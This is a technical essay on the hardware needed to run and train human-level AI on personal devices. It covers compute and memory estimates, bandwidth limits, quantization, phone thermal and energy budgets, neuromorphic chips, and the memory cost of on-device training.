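A lot depends on Byrnes's discount of a factor of 100, which he admits he doesn't justify. If each spike takes 100 operations, as Carlsmith says it could, Byrnes's count rises to as much as 10¹⁶. A brain would then take about 100 cards, or one card if the discount brings the count back down to 10¹⁴. The discount also assumes that somebody has worked out how the brain learns.

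Byrnes gives a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC from January 2023, with an RTX 4090, is enough to run human-level AGI at human speed. He gives an 85% chance that one on sale in 2033 will be enough to run it at a fifth of human speed or faster. In both cases, he assumes that people have had about three years to make such a system efficient since it became widely known how to build one. Neither number is the chance that the system will exist by 2033, so someone could accept both and still expect AGI to be a century away.

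### Whether a brain's knowledge would fit on the card

The card also has to hold everything the system knows and read it quickly enough. Byrnes first estimated how much a person knows by comparing it with GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI language model with 175 billion weights. He guessed that GPT-3 would compress to about 100 GB, and that it held 100 times as much as any person knows about grammar, vocabulary, celebrities, insects and so on. That would put a person's knowledge of such things at about 1 GB. He thought roughly a tenth of the cortex stores it, so he estimated that the whole cortex stores 10 GB or less. As a check, he noted that someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also end up with about 10 GB. He thought that rate was, if anything, too high.

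An RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory and reads about 1,000 GB a second, so it could hold 10 GB and read all of it about 100 times a second.

But 10 GB is a strangely small amount for 100 trillion synapses, at about a thousandth of a bit each. Byrnes suggests that this is because synapses do calculations as well as store knowledge, so a fact needed in 1,000 different calculations may take up 1,000 synapses. For example, each small patch of the visual cortex covers a small part of the view and has to learn separately how to detect an edge. An artificial network can learn this once and use the same weights everywhere.

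One commenter objected that the comparison with GPT-3 assumes its conclusion, because nobody knows whether a language model of that period stored everything needed for human-level use of language. Another cited Kim Peek, an American said to have memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimated that the text alone would need about 3 GB, and possibly a good deal more. In June 2024 he added a correction that raised his limit from 10 GB to 100 GB.

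Byrnes says the correction hardly affects his conclusion, because he had already left plenty of room for error. But it means the knowledge no longer fits on a gaming PC's graphics card. Even the RTX 5090 has only 32 GB, so holding 100 GB would take four of them. An RTX 4090 with enough memory could still read 100 GB only ten times a second. The MacBook Pro with 128 GB could just about hold it all, and could read it about six times a second.

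Ten complete readings a second might be enough, since Byrnes guesses that a thought takes about 0.3 seconds, which would allow three readings per thought. He also doubts that people search everything they know each time they think. Someone looking at a painting may not notice that it resembles a drawing a friend made at school until the friend mentions the drawing, and then the resemblance is obvious. If the brain searched all its memories several times a second, the person would have noticed without the reminder. A machine that searched as selectively could leave most of its knowledge unread at any given moment, but it would still have to store all of it.

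Byrnes's second correction, made in 2024, matters more for a machine that is supposed to learn. He had confused the amount of useful information in a brain with the capacity the brain needs. A system that is still learning may have to keep track of a huge number of possible explanations, nearly all of them wrong, in case evidence builds up for one of them. This would explain why developers get better results by training a large model and then compressing it than by training a small one, since they can discard the wrong explanations once training is over.

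A PC that ran a finished model would need only the compressed version, but one that kept learning from its owner might also need the extra space. Byrnes guesses that less than 1% of the brain's activity uses the extra space, and he expects researchers to find ways around the problem. But he lists among his main doubts the possibility that synapses are the right thing to count and AGI would need 10 to 100 terabytes (TB). Holding that much would take about 300 to 3,000 RTX 5090s, at 32 GB per card.

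### The problem of scattered connections

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI hardware and the brain, criticised a draft of Byrnes's argument. He thought the brain might store information so loosely because that reduces the arithmetic it has to do. If so, a compact version would need far more arithmetic than the brain does, and Byrnes couldn't claim both the low memory figure and the low arithmetic figure. Programs that store three-dimensional scenes involve the same trade-off. Some store the scene in a small neural network, and have to use every weight to find the colour of a single point. Others store it in a large table, which takes up far more memory but gives the colour in a few steps.

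A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* made a related case in numbers. He accepted that about 10¹⁴ spikes arrive at synapses each second, but pointed out that they are scattered. A graphics card reaches its top speed only when it multiplies solid blocks of numbers. In the brain, most of the possible connections between neighbouring neurons don't exist, and most of those that do exist are silent at any moment. On a card, all these gaps become zeros, and the card spends time multiplying by them. The commenter estimated that the brain's network would fill out to 10¹⁵ connections on a card, most of them zeros. Updating them 100 times a second would take 10¹⁷ operations a second, or about 1,200 RTX 4090s. (Carlsmith's lower figures leave out this waste. He regards it as an engineering problem that new chips could solve.)

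The commenter also calculated the memory bandwidth needed. A machine that serves one person has to read a new weight for nearly every operation, so if each weight takes up one byte, 10¹⁴ operations a second require reading 10¹⁴ bytes a second. That would take 100 RTX 4090s, which each read 10¹² bytes a second, or 56 RTX 5090s, which have faster memory. But if every synapse needs its own byte, the machine must hold 10¹⁴ bytes, or 100 TB, and 56 RTX 5090s hold less than 2 TB.

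Another commenter, a computer engineer who works on AI chips, reached a similar conclusion. He estimated that a brain's weights would take up 68 TB. By his calculation, fewer than 50 data-centre cards could do the arithmetic, but holding the weights would take 960, at a total cost of perhaps $50 million.

Byrnes replied that these calculations estimate what it would take to copy the brain's wiring onto the chip one synapse at a time, which he sees no reason to do. The brain might represent an idea by activating a scattered group of neurons, for example, but a program could just give the idea a serial number. He also pointed out that existing models recognise speech, interpret images and control robots with 100 to 100,000 times less memory than 68 TB. The engineer conceded a machine probably wouldn't need exactly that much, but still thought one RTX 4090 would be too little.

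To answer Cannell, Byrnes compared the brain with GPT-3, which stores its knowledge compactly. If storing knowledge loosely reduces the arithmetic needed, the brain should need less than GPT-3 for a similar amount of thinking. He assumed that the parts of the cortex that deal with language and ideas do 10¹³ operations a second, a tenth of his total for the brain. A thought that lasts 0.3 seconds would then take 3 × 10¹² operations. He estimated that GPT-3 takes about 3 × 10¹¹ operations to process one token and learn from it. On those figures, GPT-3 uses about a tenth as much arithmetic for a token as the brain uses for a thought.

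This comparison is rough and probably overstates GPT-3's advantage. By the usual rule of six operations per weight for each training token, GPT-3 should need about 10¹² operations per token, which reduces its advantage to a factor of three. Treating one token as one thought is also questionable. The first commenter argued that GPT-3 and the brain were about equal, given how uncertain the numbers are. He added that the brain's language areas learn from perhaps 100 times less data. In his view, the brain resembles a very large model trained on very little text, whereas developers train smaller models on far more.

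If he is right, the extra synapses are what allow people to learn from few examples. A compact model could then hold as much knowledge as a person but not learn like one, and a single gaming card would be much too small for the assistant that learns a new job from its owner. Byrnes considers this position coherent but mostly wrong. He thinks people learn better because the brain uses a different method, and that the number of synapses matters little. Nobody has built a system that would settle the question. Until someone does, the estimate of 10¹⁴ operations a second is better supported than the claim that everything would fit in 24 GB.

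### Estimates from a 1995 home computer to thousands of cards

Some people think even a gaming card is far more than necessary. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, said he would not be surprised if people could eventually get AGI running on a home computer from 1995, though it might take a hundred or a thousand years to get close. He thought a superintelligence could probably do it on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. Byrnes knew of no written argument for either claim. A 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory, which he suspects is too little to hold the knowledge needed in a world as complicated as this one. Another critic calculated that the chip would be too slow to do even a few operations on each pixel of live video.

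Chess, which people once thought drew on the whole of human intelligence, turned out to need much less than a brain. Byrnes estimates that a program with fewer than 50 million weights can now play better than any person, while a honey bee has about a billion synapses. Science and everyday learning may not turn out to need so little.

Forecasters have predicted that human-level AI will need far more computing power than a gaming PC has. A question on Metaculus, a website that combines people's predictions, asks how much computing a human-level AI will need five years after one is first demonstrated. When Byrnes looked in January 2023, the median of 108 people's answers was 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, which is about what 3,600 RTX 4090s or 2,900 RTX 5090s can do.

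Byrnes thinks the forecasters' figure is at least 3,000 times too high. He found only one detailed argument for it on the site, from the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who expected evolution to have made the brain nearly as energy-efficient as physics allows. If so, the brain's energy use would show that it does an enormous amount of computing. Byrnes replied that neurons spend much of their energy on other things. For example, a nerve fibre uses energy along its whole length just to carry a spike from one place to another.

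The forecasters may also have been thinking of a different kind of machine. The Metaculus question sets a lower standard than von Neumann's abilities, and Byrnes suggests that an enormous language model might meet it by brute force. Such a model could need thousands of cards even if a better design needed only one. The two estimates could then both be right, and the hardware needed would depend on which kind of system came first.

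### Enough hardware, but no algorithm

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) repeated his estimate that one gaming card would be enough and extended it to training from scratch. He also says that nobody knows how the cortex works. It has about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of cells, and there are dozens of competing theories about what the layers do. Researchers have simulated some of these theories, but Byrnes calls the results toy models with no practical use. A program based on a complete and correct theory could see, talk and do science.

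This gap is also Byrnes's biggest worry about his hardware estimate. Researchers might build AGI without discovering some important principle that makes the brain efficient, and make up for it with more computing. He thinks this is the most likely way for his figure to turn out at least 1,000 times too low.

Better measurements of the brain might not be enough to find the missing principle. Jonas and Kording (2017) applied common neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502, a simple computer chip. They could observe and alter every part of the chip, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain. The methods revealed patterns in the chip's activity but did not explain how it processes information.

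Computing power alone can be of little help in simulating a brain, as the roundworm *C. elegans* shows. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Even with the detailed Hodgkin–Huxley model, simulating all 302 would take fewer than 400 million operations a second, so one RTX 5090 has enough arithmetic speed for more than 250,000 worms. Yet as of Carlsmith's 2020 report, nobody had simulated a worm that behaved like a real one in a wide range of situations.

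## What limits running a model on a phone, laptop or gaming PC

Memory is usually the main limit on the models people already run at home. The weights have to fit in it, and the processor has to read them quickly enough to keep a conversation going. Arithmetic speed is rarely the limit, and one gaming card may have enough of it to match a brain. On a phone, heat and battery life are the next limits after memory.

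### Why memory runs out before arithmetic

A standard language model uses each of its weights about once to write a token, for one multiplication and one addition. A 4-bit weight takes up half a byte, so the processor does four operations for every byte it reads from memory. The RTX 5090 reads 1,790 GB a second, enough for about 7 trillion operations a second. It could do 105 trillion in ordinary arithmetic, so it spends more than 90% of its time waiting for data from memory.

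The top speed therefore depends on how long the processor takes to read the weights:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) uses this formula to compare chips and points out that faster arithmetic does not change the result.

At 4 bits per weight, a model with 3 billion weights takes up 1.5 GB. A phone with a memory bandwidth of 50 to 90 GB a second can read all the weights 33 to 60 times a second, so it can write at most 33 to 60 tokens a second. A model with 32 billion weights takes up 16 GB, so an RTX 5090, which has a bandwidth of 1,790 GB a second, can write at most 112 tokens a second. The table gives the same calculation for the other machines.

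| Machine | Memory bandwidth | Most tokens per second: 3 billion weights (1.5 GB) | 8 billion weights (4 GB) | 32 billion weights (16 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 50–90 GB/s | 33–60 | 13–23, if 4 GB is free | Doesn't fit |
| MacBook Pro, M6 | 153–170 GB/s | 102–113 | 38–43 | About 10, with 32 GB of memory |
| MacBook Pro, M5 Max | 460–614 GB/s | 307–409 | 115–154 | 29–38 |
| RTX Spark N1X | 300 GB/s | 200 | 75 | 19 |
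| RTX 5090 | 1,790 GB/s | 1,193 | 448 | 112 |

Real machines run slower than the formula allows. For *LLM Inference at the Edge*, Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026) ran the same model on several devices and had it write an essay. The model has 1.5 billion weights and takes up about 0.75 GB at 4 bits. At that size, the formula's limit for a phone is 67 to 120 tokens a second. An iPhone 16 Pro peaked at 40 and fell to 24 once it was hot, while a Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra peaked at 12 and settled at about 10. A model twice as large should run at roughly half the speed, so the iPhone would probably generate 12 to 20 tokens a second with a model of 3 billion weights.

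Software accounts for part of the shortfall. The Samsung phone took 91 seconds to read a 258-token prompt that the iPhone read in half a second, mainly because the team had set up its program to work in small steps that kept the phone cool.

The same tests included the Hailo-10H, a low-power AI chip, attached to a small hobbyist computer. The chip's maker advertises 40 trillion operations a second. In the tests it generated 6.9 tokens a second, which takes about 21 billion operations a second, roughly one two-thousandth of the advertised speed. The team mainly blames the chip's slow memory. Apple seems to have reached a similar conclusion. According to Patel and Singh, the rated speed of the iPhone's AI processor stayed at about 35 trillion operations a second from 2023, while the company emphasised memory bandwidth.

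Even a slow model can write fast enough for someone reading or listening to its answer. *EnerInfer* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people read about 4.8 tokens a second and listened to 3.3. At half its maximum speed with the 32-billion-weight model, an RTX 5090 would still generate text more than ten times as fast as people read. But many recent models work through a problem in writing before they answer. At 12 tokens a second, the user would wait almost three minutes for a model to write 2,000 tokens of working.

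The formula applies when the processor reads all the weights again for each token. When it already has several tokens to work on, mainly when reading a prompt, it can read a weight once and use it for many of them. This makes reading a prompt 15 to 25 times as fast as writing a reply, according to Zou and colleagues. Data centres gain in a similar way by serving many people at once.

A device with one user can get some of this benefit through speculative decoding. A small model predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in a single pass through its weights. The Edge AI and Vision Alliance says this makes text generation two to three times as fast. However, the small model takes up extra memory, and its wrong predictions waste computation.

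### How a long conversation fills the memory

A transformer keeps a record of every token in its input, called the key-value cache, and reads the record again for each token it writes. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) includes this in the formula by adding the size of the cache to the size of the weights:

shortest time per token = (bytes of weights + bytes of cache) ÷ memory bandwidth

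For Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, the cache takes up about 131 kilobytes per token at 16-bit precision. Patel and Singh calculate that it would take up 0.54 GB for about 4,000 tokens and 17.2 GB for about 131,000 tokens, a longer input than the original model was built to accept. The model's weights take up only 4 GB at 4-bit precision. The longer input would cut the maximum speed on an RTX 5090 from 448 tokens a second to 84.

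This is a serious problem for an assistant that learns by keeping notes in its input. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a hypothetical assistant with room for 500,000 tokens of notes. With a cache like Llama 3's, those notes would need about 66 GB of memory, which only the laptops with the most memory could hold. A phone with half a gigabyte to spare could hold about 4,000 tokens, or notes on four tasks at 1,000 tokens each.

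Better designs can shrink the cache. Models from the Chinese company DeepSeek compress it to about a tenth of its size in the original transformer design, apparently without losing quality. Llama 3 already saves some space by sharing cache entries between parts of the network, so it would gain less from switching to DeepSeek's method. Software can also drop or compress parts of the cache, which the Edge AI and Vision Alliance says often helps more with long inputs than compressing the weights further. Keeping notes on disk until the assistant needs them avoids the problem, provided it finds the right ones.

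### What compression saves, and what it costs

By Patel and Singh's comparison, quantizing a model's weights from 16 bits to 4 raises its maximum speed about as much as two generations of data-centre cards did. The model loses some accuracy, because a 4-bit weight can take only 16 different values. Methods such as GPTQ reduce this loss by adjusting the weights not yet rounded to make up for each rounding error. GPTQ can quantize a model with 175 billion weights in a few hours on a data-centre card.

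Rounding the numbers that pass between layers is harder than rounding the weights. In larger models, a few of these numbers are about 100 times bigger than the rest. Suppose most are between −1 and 1, but some reach −100 or 100. An 8-bit number has 256 possible values, so spacing those values evenly from −100 to 100 leaves gaps of about 0.8. Almost everything between −1 and 1 then rounds to one of three values, and the network loses most of the detail. Developers can keep the few large numbers at higher precision or rescale them before rounding. They can also keep all these numbers at 16 bits and round only the weights, which still provides most of the memory savings.

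At 2 bits, each weight has only four possible values. Apple simulated this rounding while training its 2025 phone model so that the network could learn to work with coarse weights, according to the *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models Tech Report 2025* (2025). The Edge AI and Vision Alliance cites a study that found models trained at 2 bits or fewer represent information differently from higher-precision models, so they are not just rounded copies of the originals.

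A mixture-of-experts model reduces how much data must be read from memory for each token, but not how much must be stored. It divides much of each layer into blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Mixtral 8×7B has 46.7 billion weights but uses only 12.9 billion for any one token. At 4 bits, an RTX 5090 would have to hold about 23 GB but read only 6.5 GB per token. The maximum speed would be about 277 tokens a second, compared with 77 for an ordinary model of the same total size.

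A mixture-of-experts model suits a machine with plenty of memory and modest bandwidth, such as a laptop with 128 GB. It is a poor fit for a phone because the next token may need any of the experts, so all of them have to be kept in memory. Some research systems get around this. Zou and colleagues cite PowerInfer2, which ran a model with 47 billion weights on a phone at 11.7 tokens a second. Reading all those weights for each token would take about 275 GB/s at 4 bits, far more than a phone's bandwidth, so the system must have left most of them unread.

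In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate the answers of a large one, which can teach it more than ordinary text would. Small distilled models can beat much larger ordinary ones at mathematics and reasoning, according to the Edge AI and Vision Alliance, though data-centre models are still better at the hardest reasoning and long conversations. The smaller model needs less memory, bandwidth and energy. But somebody first has to build the large model, and the small one's abilities depend on what the developer trained it to imitate.

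A small model can also make up for its size by trying several approaches to a hard question. Llama 3.2 1B can outperform a model with 8 billion weights this way. This method saves memory but uses more time and energy, so it suits a gaming PC better than a phone.

### The models in Apple's and Google's phones

In June 2026, Apple announced two models for its devices that it built with Google. AFM 3 Core has 3 billion weights and uses all of them for every token. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion and uses between 1 and 4 billion at a time, depending on the task. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* reports that Apple distilled the whole AFM family from Google's Gemini models.

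At 4 bits each, 20 billion weights would take up 10 GB, far more memory than a phone has free. Apple therefore keeps the full model in flash storage, where the phone also keeps apps and photos. Flash is too slow for the phone to fetch new experts for every token, as an ordinary mixture-of-experts model would require. Instead, a small part of the model selects a set of experts based on the request. The phone copies them into memory alongside the weights used for every request, and the model generates text with that set, changing it only occasionally. Experts selected for a whole request probably suit each token less well than experts selected one token at a time.

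In August, Patel and Singh wrote that no mixture-of-experts model was practical on a device with about 8 GB of memory and 10 watts of power. Apple's model doesn't quite disprove this, since it needs a phone with 12 GB of memory, according to MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple's Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced*.

Apple uses the larger model for speech. Its graders gave the new voices an average of 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.87 for the old ones, and preferred the new dictation 44.7% of the time and the old 17.6%. For general text, they preferred AFM 3 Core to its 2025 predecessor on 45.6% of prompts and the predecessor on 23.3%. Apple ran these tests itself against its older products, so they don't show how the models compare with other companies' models. A model on Apple's servers handles complex reasoning and tasks in which the assistant operates other software.

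Google's equivalent is Gemini Nano 4, which is based on two of its open-weight Gemma 4 models, E2B and E4B. Both work with text, images and audio and support over 140 languages, according to *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* (Chou and Chang, 2026). E2B is three times as fast as E4B, which is meant for harder tasks. Google's examples are modest tasks, such as checking a comment against a website's rules, working out how much of each paycheque to save to reach a target, setting a reminder ten hours before an event, and reading handwriting in a photo. Google claims that the new model is up to four times as fast as earlier versions and uses up to 60% less battery.

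Earlier versions of Gemini Nano had reached over 140 million devices by April 2026, according to the Android Developers Blog (2026). In August, only seven phones supported the new version, all Pixel 11 models or Samsung's latest foldables, according to Android Authority's *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?* (2026). Google's most advanced phone features, which it calls Gemini Intelligence, need at least 12 GB of memory and a flagship chip, according to 9to5Google.

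Neither company describes an on-device model that changes its weights in response to the phone's owner. Apple says it doesn't train its models on users' private data or on their interactions. Its larger model loads different experts for different requests, but it only selects among experts that the developers have already trained.

### Memory is getting more expensive

These models need 12 GB of memory, which has become unusually expensive. Memory used to make up 10–15% of the cost of a phone's parts, but by early 2026 it made up 30–40%, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce in HotHardware's *Smartphone Production Under Siege As Memory Prices Continue To Soar*. TrendForce warned that manufacturers might respond by reducing phones' specifications as well as raising prices.

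The market research firm IDC has raised its phone price forecasts several times. In February, it expected the average price to rise 14% in 2026, to $523 (Yang and Chang, 2026, *AI is gobbling up the world's memory chips*, CNN). In August, it put the increase at 27.6%, to $581, with memory costing more than four times as much as a year earlier (IDC, 2026). Its December forecast for 2027 is $682 (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). IDC also expects phone shipments to fall to 953 million in 2027, the lowest since 2012.

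The memory shortage affects cheap phones most. IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to 180 million in 2027, according to ChannelNews' *Smartphone Prices Could Jump 30% In 2027 As AI Fuels Memory Shortage*. AI orders and long-term contracts already take up about half of the available memory production, and some cloud companies have secured supplies into 2030 and 2031. IDC expects average phone prices to peak in the second quarter of 2028.

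Gibson (2026), in *RAMageddon puts pressure on smartphone prices*, reported in October that the memory shortage had led laptop makers to raise prices before phone makers did, and that it was changing how much memory phones carry. Personal devices may therefore gain memory more slowly over the next two years than they have in the past. Better compression could make up for some of this, since a model that works at 2 bits needs half the memory of the same model at 4 bits.

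### How much power a phone can use

A phone also has to get rid of the heat its processor produces. Zou and colleagues give 42°C as the point at which the back of a phone becomes uncomfortable. By a rough estimate, a large phone in a 25°C room can use about 4 watts continuously without getting hotter than that. It has about 0.025 square metres of surface, and in still air each square metre loses roughly 10 watts for every degree it is warmer than the air. At 17 degrees warmer, the phone loses 0.025 × 17 × 10, or about 4 watts, and less if it is in a case or a pocket. A phone can use more power for short periods while it warms up.

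Tummalapalli and colleagues had an iPhone 16 Pro generate 20 essays of 819 tokens each, with one second between them. The phone warmed up quickly. By the third essay, it had slowed from a peak of 40 tokens a second to about 25, and it finished at 24. The S24 Ultra's speed dropped less, by about 15% on average after it settled, but the team had turned off its screen and limited its input to keep it cool. They tested only one phone of each kind.

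The S24 Ultra used about 1.6 watts, or 0.146 joules per token generated. An RTX 4050 laptop used about 0.3 joules per token, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the laptop measurement covered only the graphics card, and the phone measurement came from its built-in battery gauge, which is imprecise. At 1.6 watts, a 15 watt-hour battery would last a little over nine hours with the screen off and nothing else running.

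The iPhone's battery is enough for occasional questions. Writing 20 essays used 5% of it, so a full charge would cover about 400 essays. An assistant that worked all day would be much harder to power. Tummalapalli and colleagues rate the iPhone as unsuitable for an assistant that handles more than 20 requests an hour.

Running a chip more slowly can save energy, because higher speeds need a higher voltage and power use rises with the square of the voltage. Phones normally run the AI processor and memory at full speed while a model generates text. In one test, Zou and colleagues cut these parts' power use by 44%, and the phone still generated more than 10 tokens a second. With another model, cutting speed by a fifth produced 40% more tokens per joule.

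Slowing down too much can increase total energy use, because the rest of the phone keeps using power while the owner waits. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) makes this point about phones that slow down because they are hot, especially in long sessions.

### The gap between a phone and a brain

A human brain uses about 20 watts. At that power, a 15 watt-hour phone battery would last 45 minutes, and the phone would soon be too hot to hold.

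Ordinary chips need more power than the brain does. The earlier estimate was that a brain-like system would need 10¹⁴ operations a second. An RTX 4090 uses 450 watts to do about 660 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so at the same efficiency 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 70 watts. That is around 17 times what a phone can shed as heat, and it would drain the phone's battery in 13 minutes.

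Newer chips narrow this gap, at least in theory. At the best-case speed NVIDIA gives for RTX Spark, 10¹⁴ operations per second would take a tenth of the chip's 45 to 80 watts, or about 5 to 8 watts. If only arithmetic used power, a phone might manage this within a few generations.

Moving data usually takes more energy than arithmetic. Patel and Singh put the energy needed to read 64 bits from main memory on older chips at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), or about 160 to 325 per byte. An arithmetic operation on the same chips takes only a few picojoules. The S24 Ultra used 0.146 joules per token, or about 195 picojoules per byte of weights, including the energy for everything else the phone was doing.

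Reading memory takes 195 picojoules a byte, so the power a brain-like system needs depends on how much it reads. If each of its 10¹⁴ operations a second required reading a separate byte, as one of Byrnes's critics argued, the reading would take almost 20,000 watts. If Byrnes was right that everything a person knows fits in 10 GB, reading all of it ten times a second would take about 20 watts, the same as the brain. A phone with 4 watts available could read it only twice a second. So even on Byrnes's optimistic figures, a phone would need memory that uses about a fifth of the energy to reach ten times a second, or a system that doesn't read most of its knowledge each time.

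Byrnes thinks energy use hardly matters, because even a chip that used 1,000 times as much power as a brain would draw 20 kilowatts and cost about $2 an hour to run at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is less than the minimum wage where he lives. This argument works for a company that wants to replace paid work. It also works for a gaming PC drawing 1,000 watts, which would cost about 10 cents an hour to run. But an ordinary American wall socket supplies at most about 1,800 watts, so a 20-kilowatt machine would not be a personal device. The argument doesn't apply to phones, which are limited by heat rather than the price of electricity.

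The laws of physics leave a great deal of room for improvement. When a computer erases a bit, two possible states become one, and the lost information has to leave as heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum, which is now called the Landauer limit:

least energy to erase one bit = *k* × *T* × ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree, and *T* is the temperature measured from absolute zero. At room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If each of the 10¹⁴ operations per second erased 100 bits, the minimum power would be 10¹⁶ × 3 × 10⁻²¹, or 0.00003 watts, over 100,000 times less than a phone can shed. Each 8-bit operation on an RTX 4090 uses more than 200 million times the minimum energy for erasing one bit. This limit isn't what keeps a brain-like system off a phone, though nobody knows how to build a practical computer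 anywhere near it.

### Chips that work more like a brain

The brain doesn't have to fetch weights from a separate memory, because the synapses that store information also take part in the computing. Neuromorphic chips copy this arrangement by keeping each artificial neuron's state next to the strengths of its connections. Most of them also use spikes, as the brain does. Connections that receive no spike do almost no work, so these chips avoid the time a graphics card wastes multiplying by zeros.

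Intel's research chip Loihi 2 has up to a million neurons and 120 million synapses. It can change the strengths of its synapses while it runs. Ordinary AI chips have no special circuits for this. Intel joined 1,152 Loihi 2 chips to make Hala Point, which Sandia National Laboratories installed in 2024. Hala Point has 1.15 billion neurons and uses about 2.6 kilowatts.

Hala Point is still much smaller and much less efficient than a brain. Each chip has 120 million synapses, and the whole machine has fewer than 140 billion. Matching the 10¹⁴ synapses of a human brain would take more than 700 of these machines and almost 2 megawatts, about 100,000 times the brain's power. A phone could power one or two of the chips. China's Darwin Monkey has more neurons (over 2 billion) and uses less power (about 2 kilowatts), but it has only about 100 billion synapses, slightly fewer per watt than Hala Point.

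IBM's NorthPole keeps memory and processing together on the chip without relying on spikes. It used up to five times less energy than NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre card, for the same image-recognition work. The spiking language model SpikeGPT has shown a similar saving, about fivefold, but its largest version has only 216 million weights. (Patel and Singh's review is the source for both figures, and they warn against comparing results from such different tasks.)

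A fivefold power saving would let a phone do with 4 watts what now takes 20, but it is hard to fit a useful model on the chip. Memory built into a processor is fast but takes up a lot of space. Groq's language-model chips use this kind of memory and hold only 230 megabytes each. Its system for a model with 70 billion weights needs 576 chips in about nine racks and generates about 300 tokens a second for each user. Even a phone model with 3 billion weights, stored at 4 bits per weight, would need seven of these chips.

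Another approach leaves the weights in ordinary memory chips and adds small processors beside them. Samsung's version can read data inside the memory at 4.92 terabytes a second, four times as fast as it can send data out. In one test, a system with this kind of memory ran the parts of a small language model that read a lot of data from memory 1.6 times as fast as an NVIDIA A100, an older data-centre card. But the added processors take up space that could hold data, a drawback when memory is scarce. They are also weak at arithmetic, so the device still needs an ordinary processor for work such as reading a prompt.

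Software is another reason people still use graphics cards. Developers have spent years writing AI programs for NVIDIA's cards, and today's language models rely mostly on large matrix multiplications, which these cards do well. Spiking chips need a different kind of network. Developers can convert an existing model to a spiking network, but the converted version often needs many time steps to produce the same result, which makes it slow. Training spiking networks from scratch works on a small scale, but the largest spiking language models are still 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the models people use.

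As of August 2026, Patel and Singh considered neuromorphic chips a promising research direction rather than a competitor for running mainstream language models. They expected the chips to be used first for small models on low-power devices. BrainChip already sells designs for milliwatt chips that can learn as they run, and it is trying to run a language model with about 1.2 billion weights entirely on a device.

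## Training a model on the device itself

A phone that can run a model with 3 billion weights can't train it in the ordinary way, because working out how to change each weight takes far more memory than running the model.

### Why training needs more memory

Nearly all language models learn by backpropagation. The software runs an example through the network, measures the error in the answer, and works backwards from the last layer to the first. At each layer it calculates the gradient of every weight, which is how much the error would change if that weight changed slightly. This depends on the input that the weight multiplies. If the input is 3, raising the weight by 0.01 raises the product by 0.03, but if the input is 300, the product rises by 3. The software therefore has to store the numbers that entered each layer, known as activations, until it works back to that layer. When the model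 is only answering a question, the software can discard most of them straight away.

Training also needs memory for the gradients and for the optimizer, which uses them to change the weights. The most common optimizer, Adam, stores two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. Developers who train at 16 bits usually also keep a 32-bit copy of the weights, because many of the changes are so small that rounding to 16 bits would erase them. The table adds up this memory for a model with 3 billion weights.

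| What the memory holds | Bytes per weight | 3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| To run the model: weights at 4 bits | 0.5 | 1.5 GB |
| To train it: weights at 16 bits | 2 | 6 GB |
| Gradients | 2 | 6 GB |
| 32-bit copy of the weights | 4 | 12 GB |
| Adam's two running averages | 8 | 24 GB |
| Total for training, before activations | 16 | 48 GB |

*MobileFineTuner* (Geng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rule of thumb, 16 GB of training memory for every billion weights, and says a typical 2025 phone has 4 to 16 GB. By this rule, even an RTX 5090 has enough memory to train only 2 billion weights, though it can run a model with 32 billion.

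Activations also take up memory, and they grow with the amount of text in each training step. The attention layers of a standard transformer produce a table with an entry for every pair of tokens, so doubling the length of a text makes the table four times as big.

### Three ways to use less

LoRA avoids most of the 48 GB by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on. Suppose a layer has a grid of 2,048 × 2,048 weights, about 4.2 million in all. Alongside this grid, LoRA adds two small ones. The first reduces the layer's 2,048 inputs to 8 numbers, and the second expands those 8 back to 2,048. Together they have 2 × 2,048 × 8 = 32,768 weights, less than 1% of the original number, and only these need gradients and optimizer state. If the add-on has 30 million weights in total, it needs about 0.5 GB. With the frozen weights stored at 4 bits each, the whole model takes about 2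 GB, not counting activations.

Training fewer weights doesn't shrink the activations to match, because the backward pass still has to go through the frozen layers. *Activation-Efficient Fine-Tuning via Sequence-Compressed Low-Rank Subspaces* (Tenison, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) points out that many methods with few trainable weights still store activations for every token, so their memory use rises with the length of the text. The paper's add-on works on a summary of the whole text instead. It performed about as well as LoRA and, on texts of 1,024 tokens, used 23% less memory on graphics cards and 47.8% less on ordinary processors, with larger savings on longer texts.

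Software can also use activation checkpointing, which saves the activations at only a few points in the network and reruns the layers in between to recalculate the rest when the backward pass needs them. This increases the arithmetic by up to about a third, which is worthwhile when a device is short of memory.

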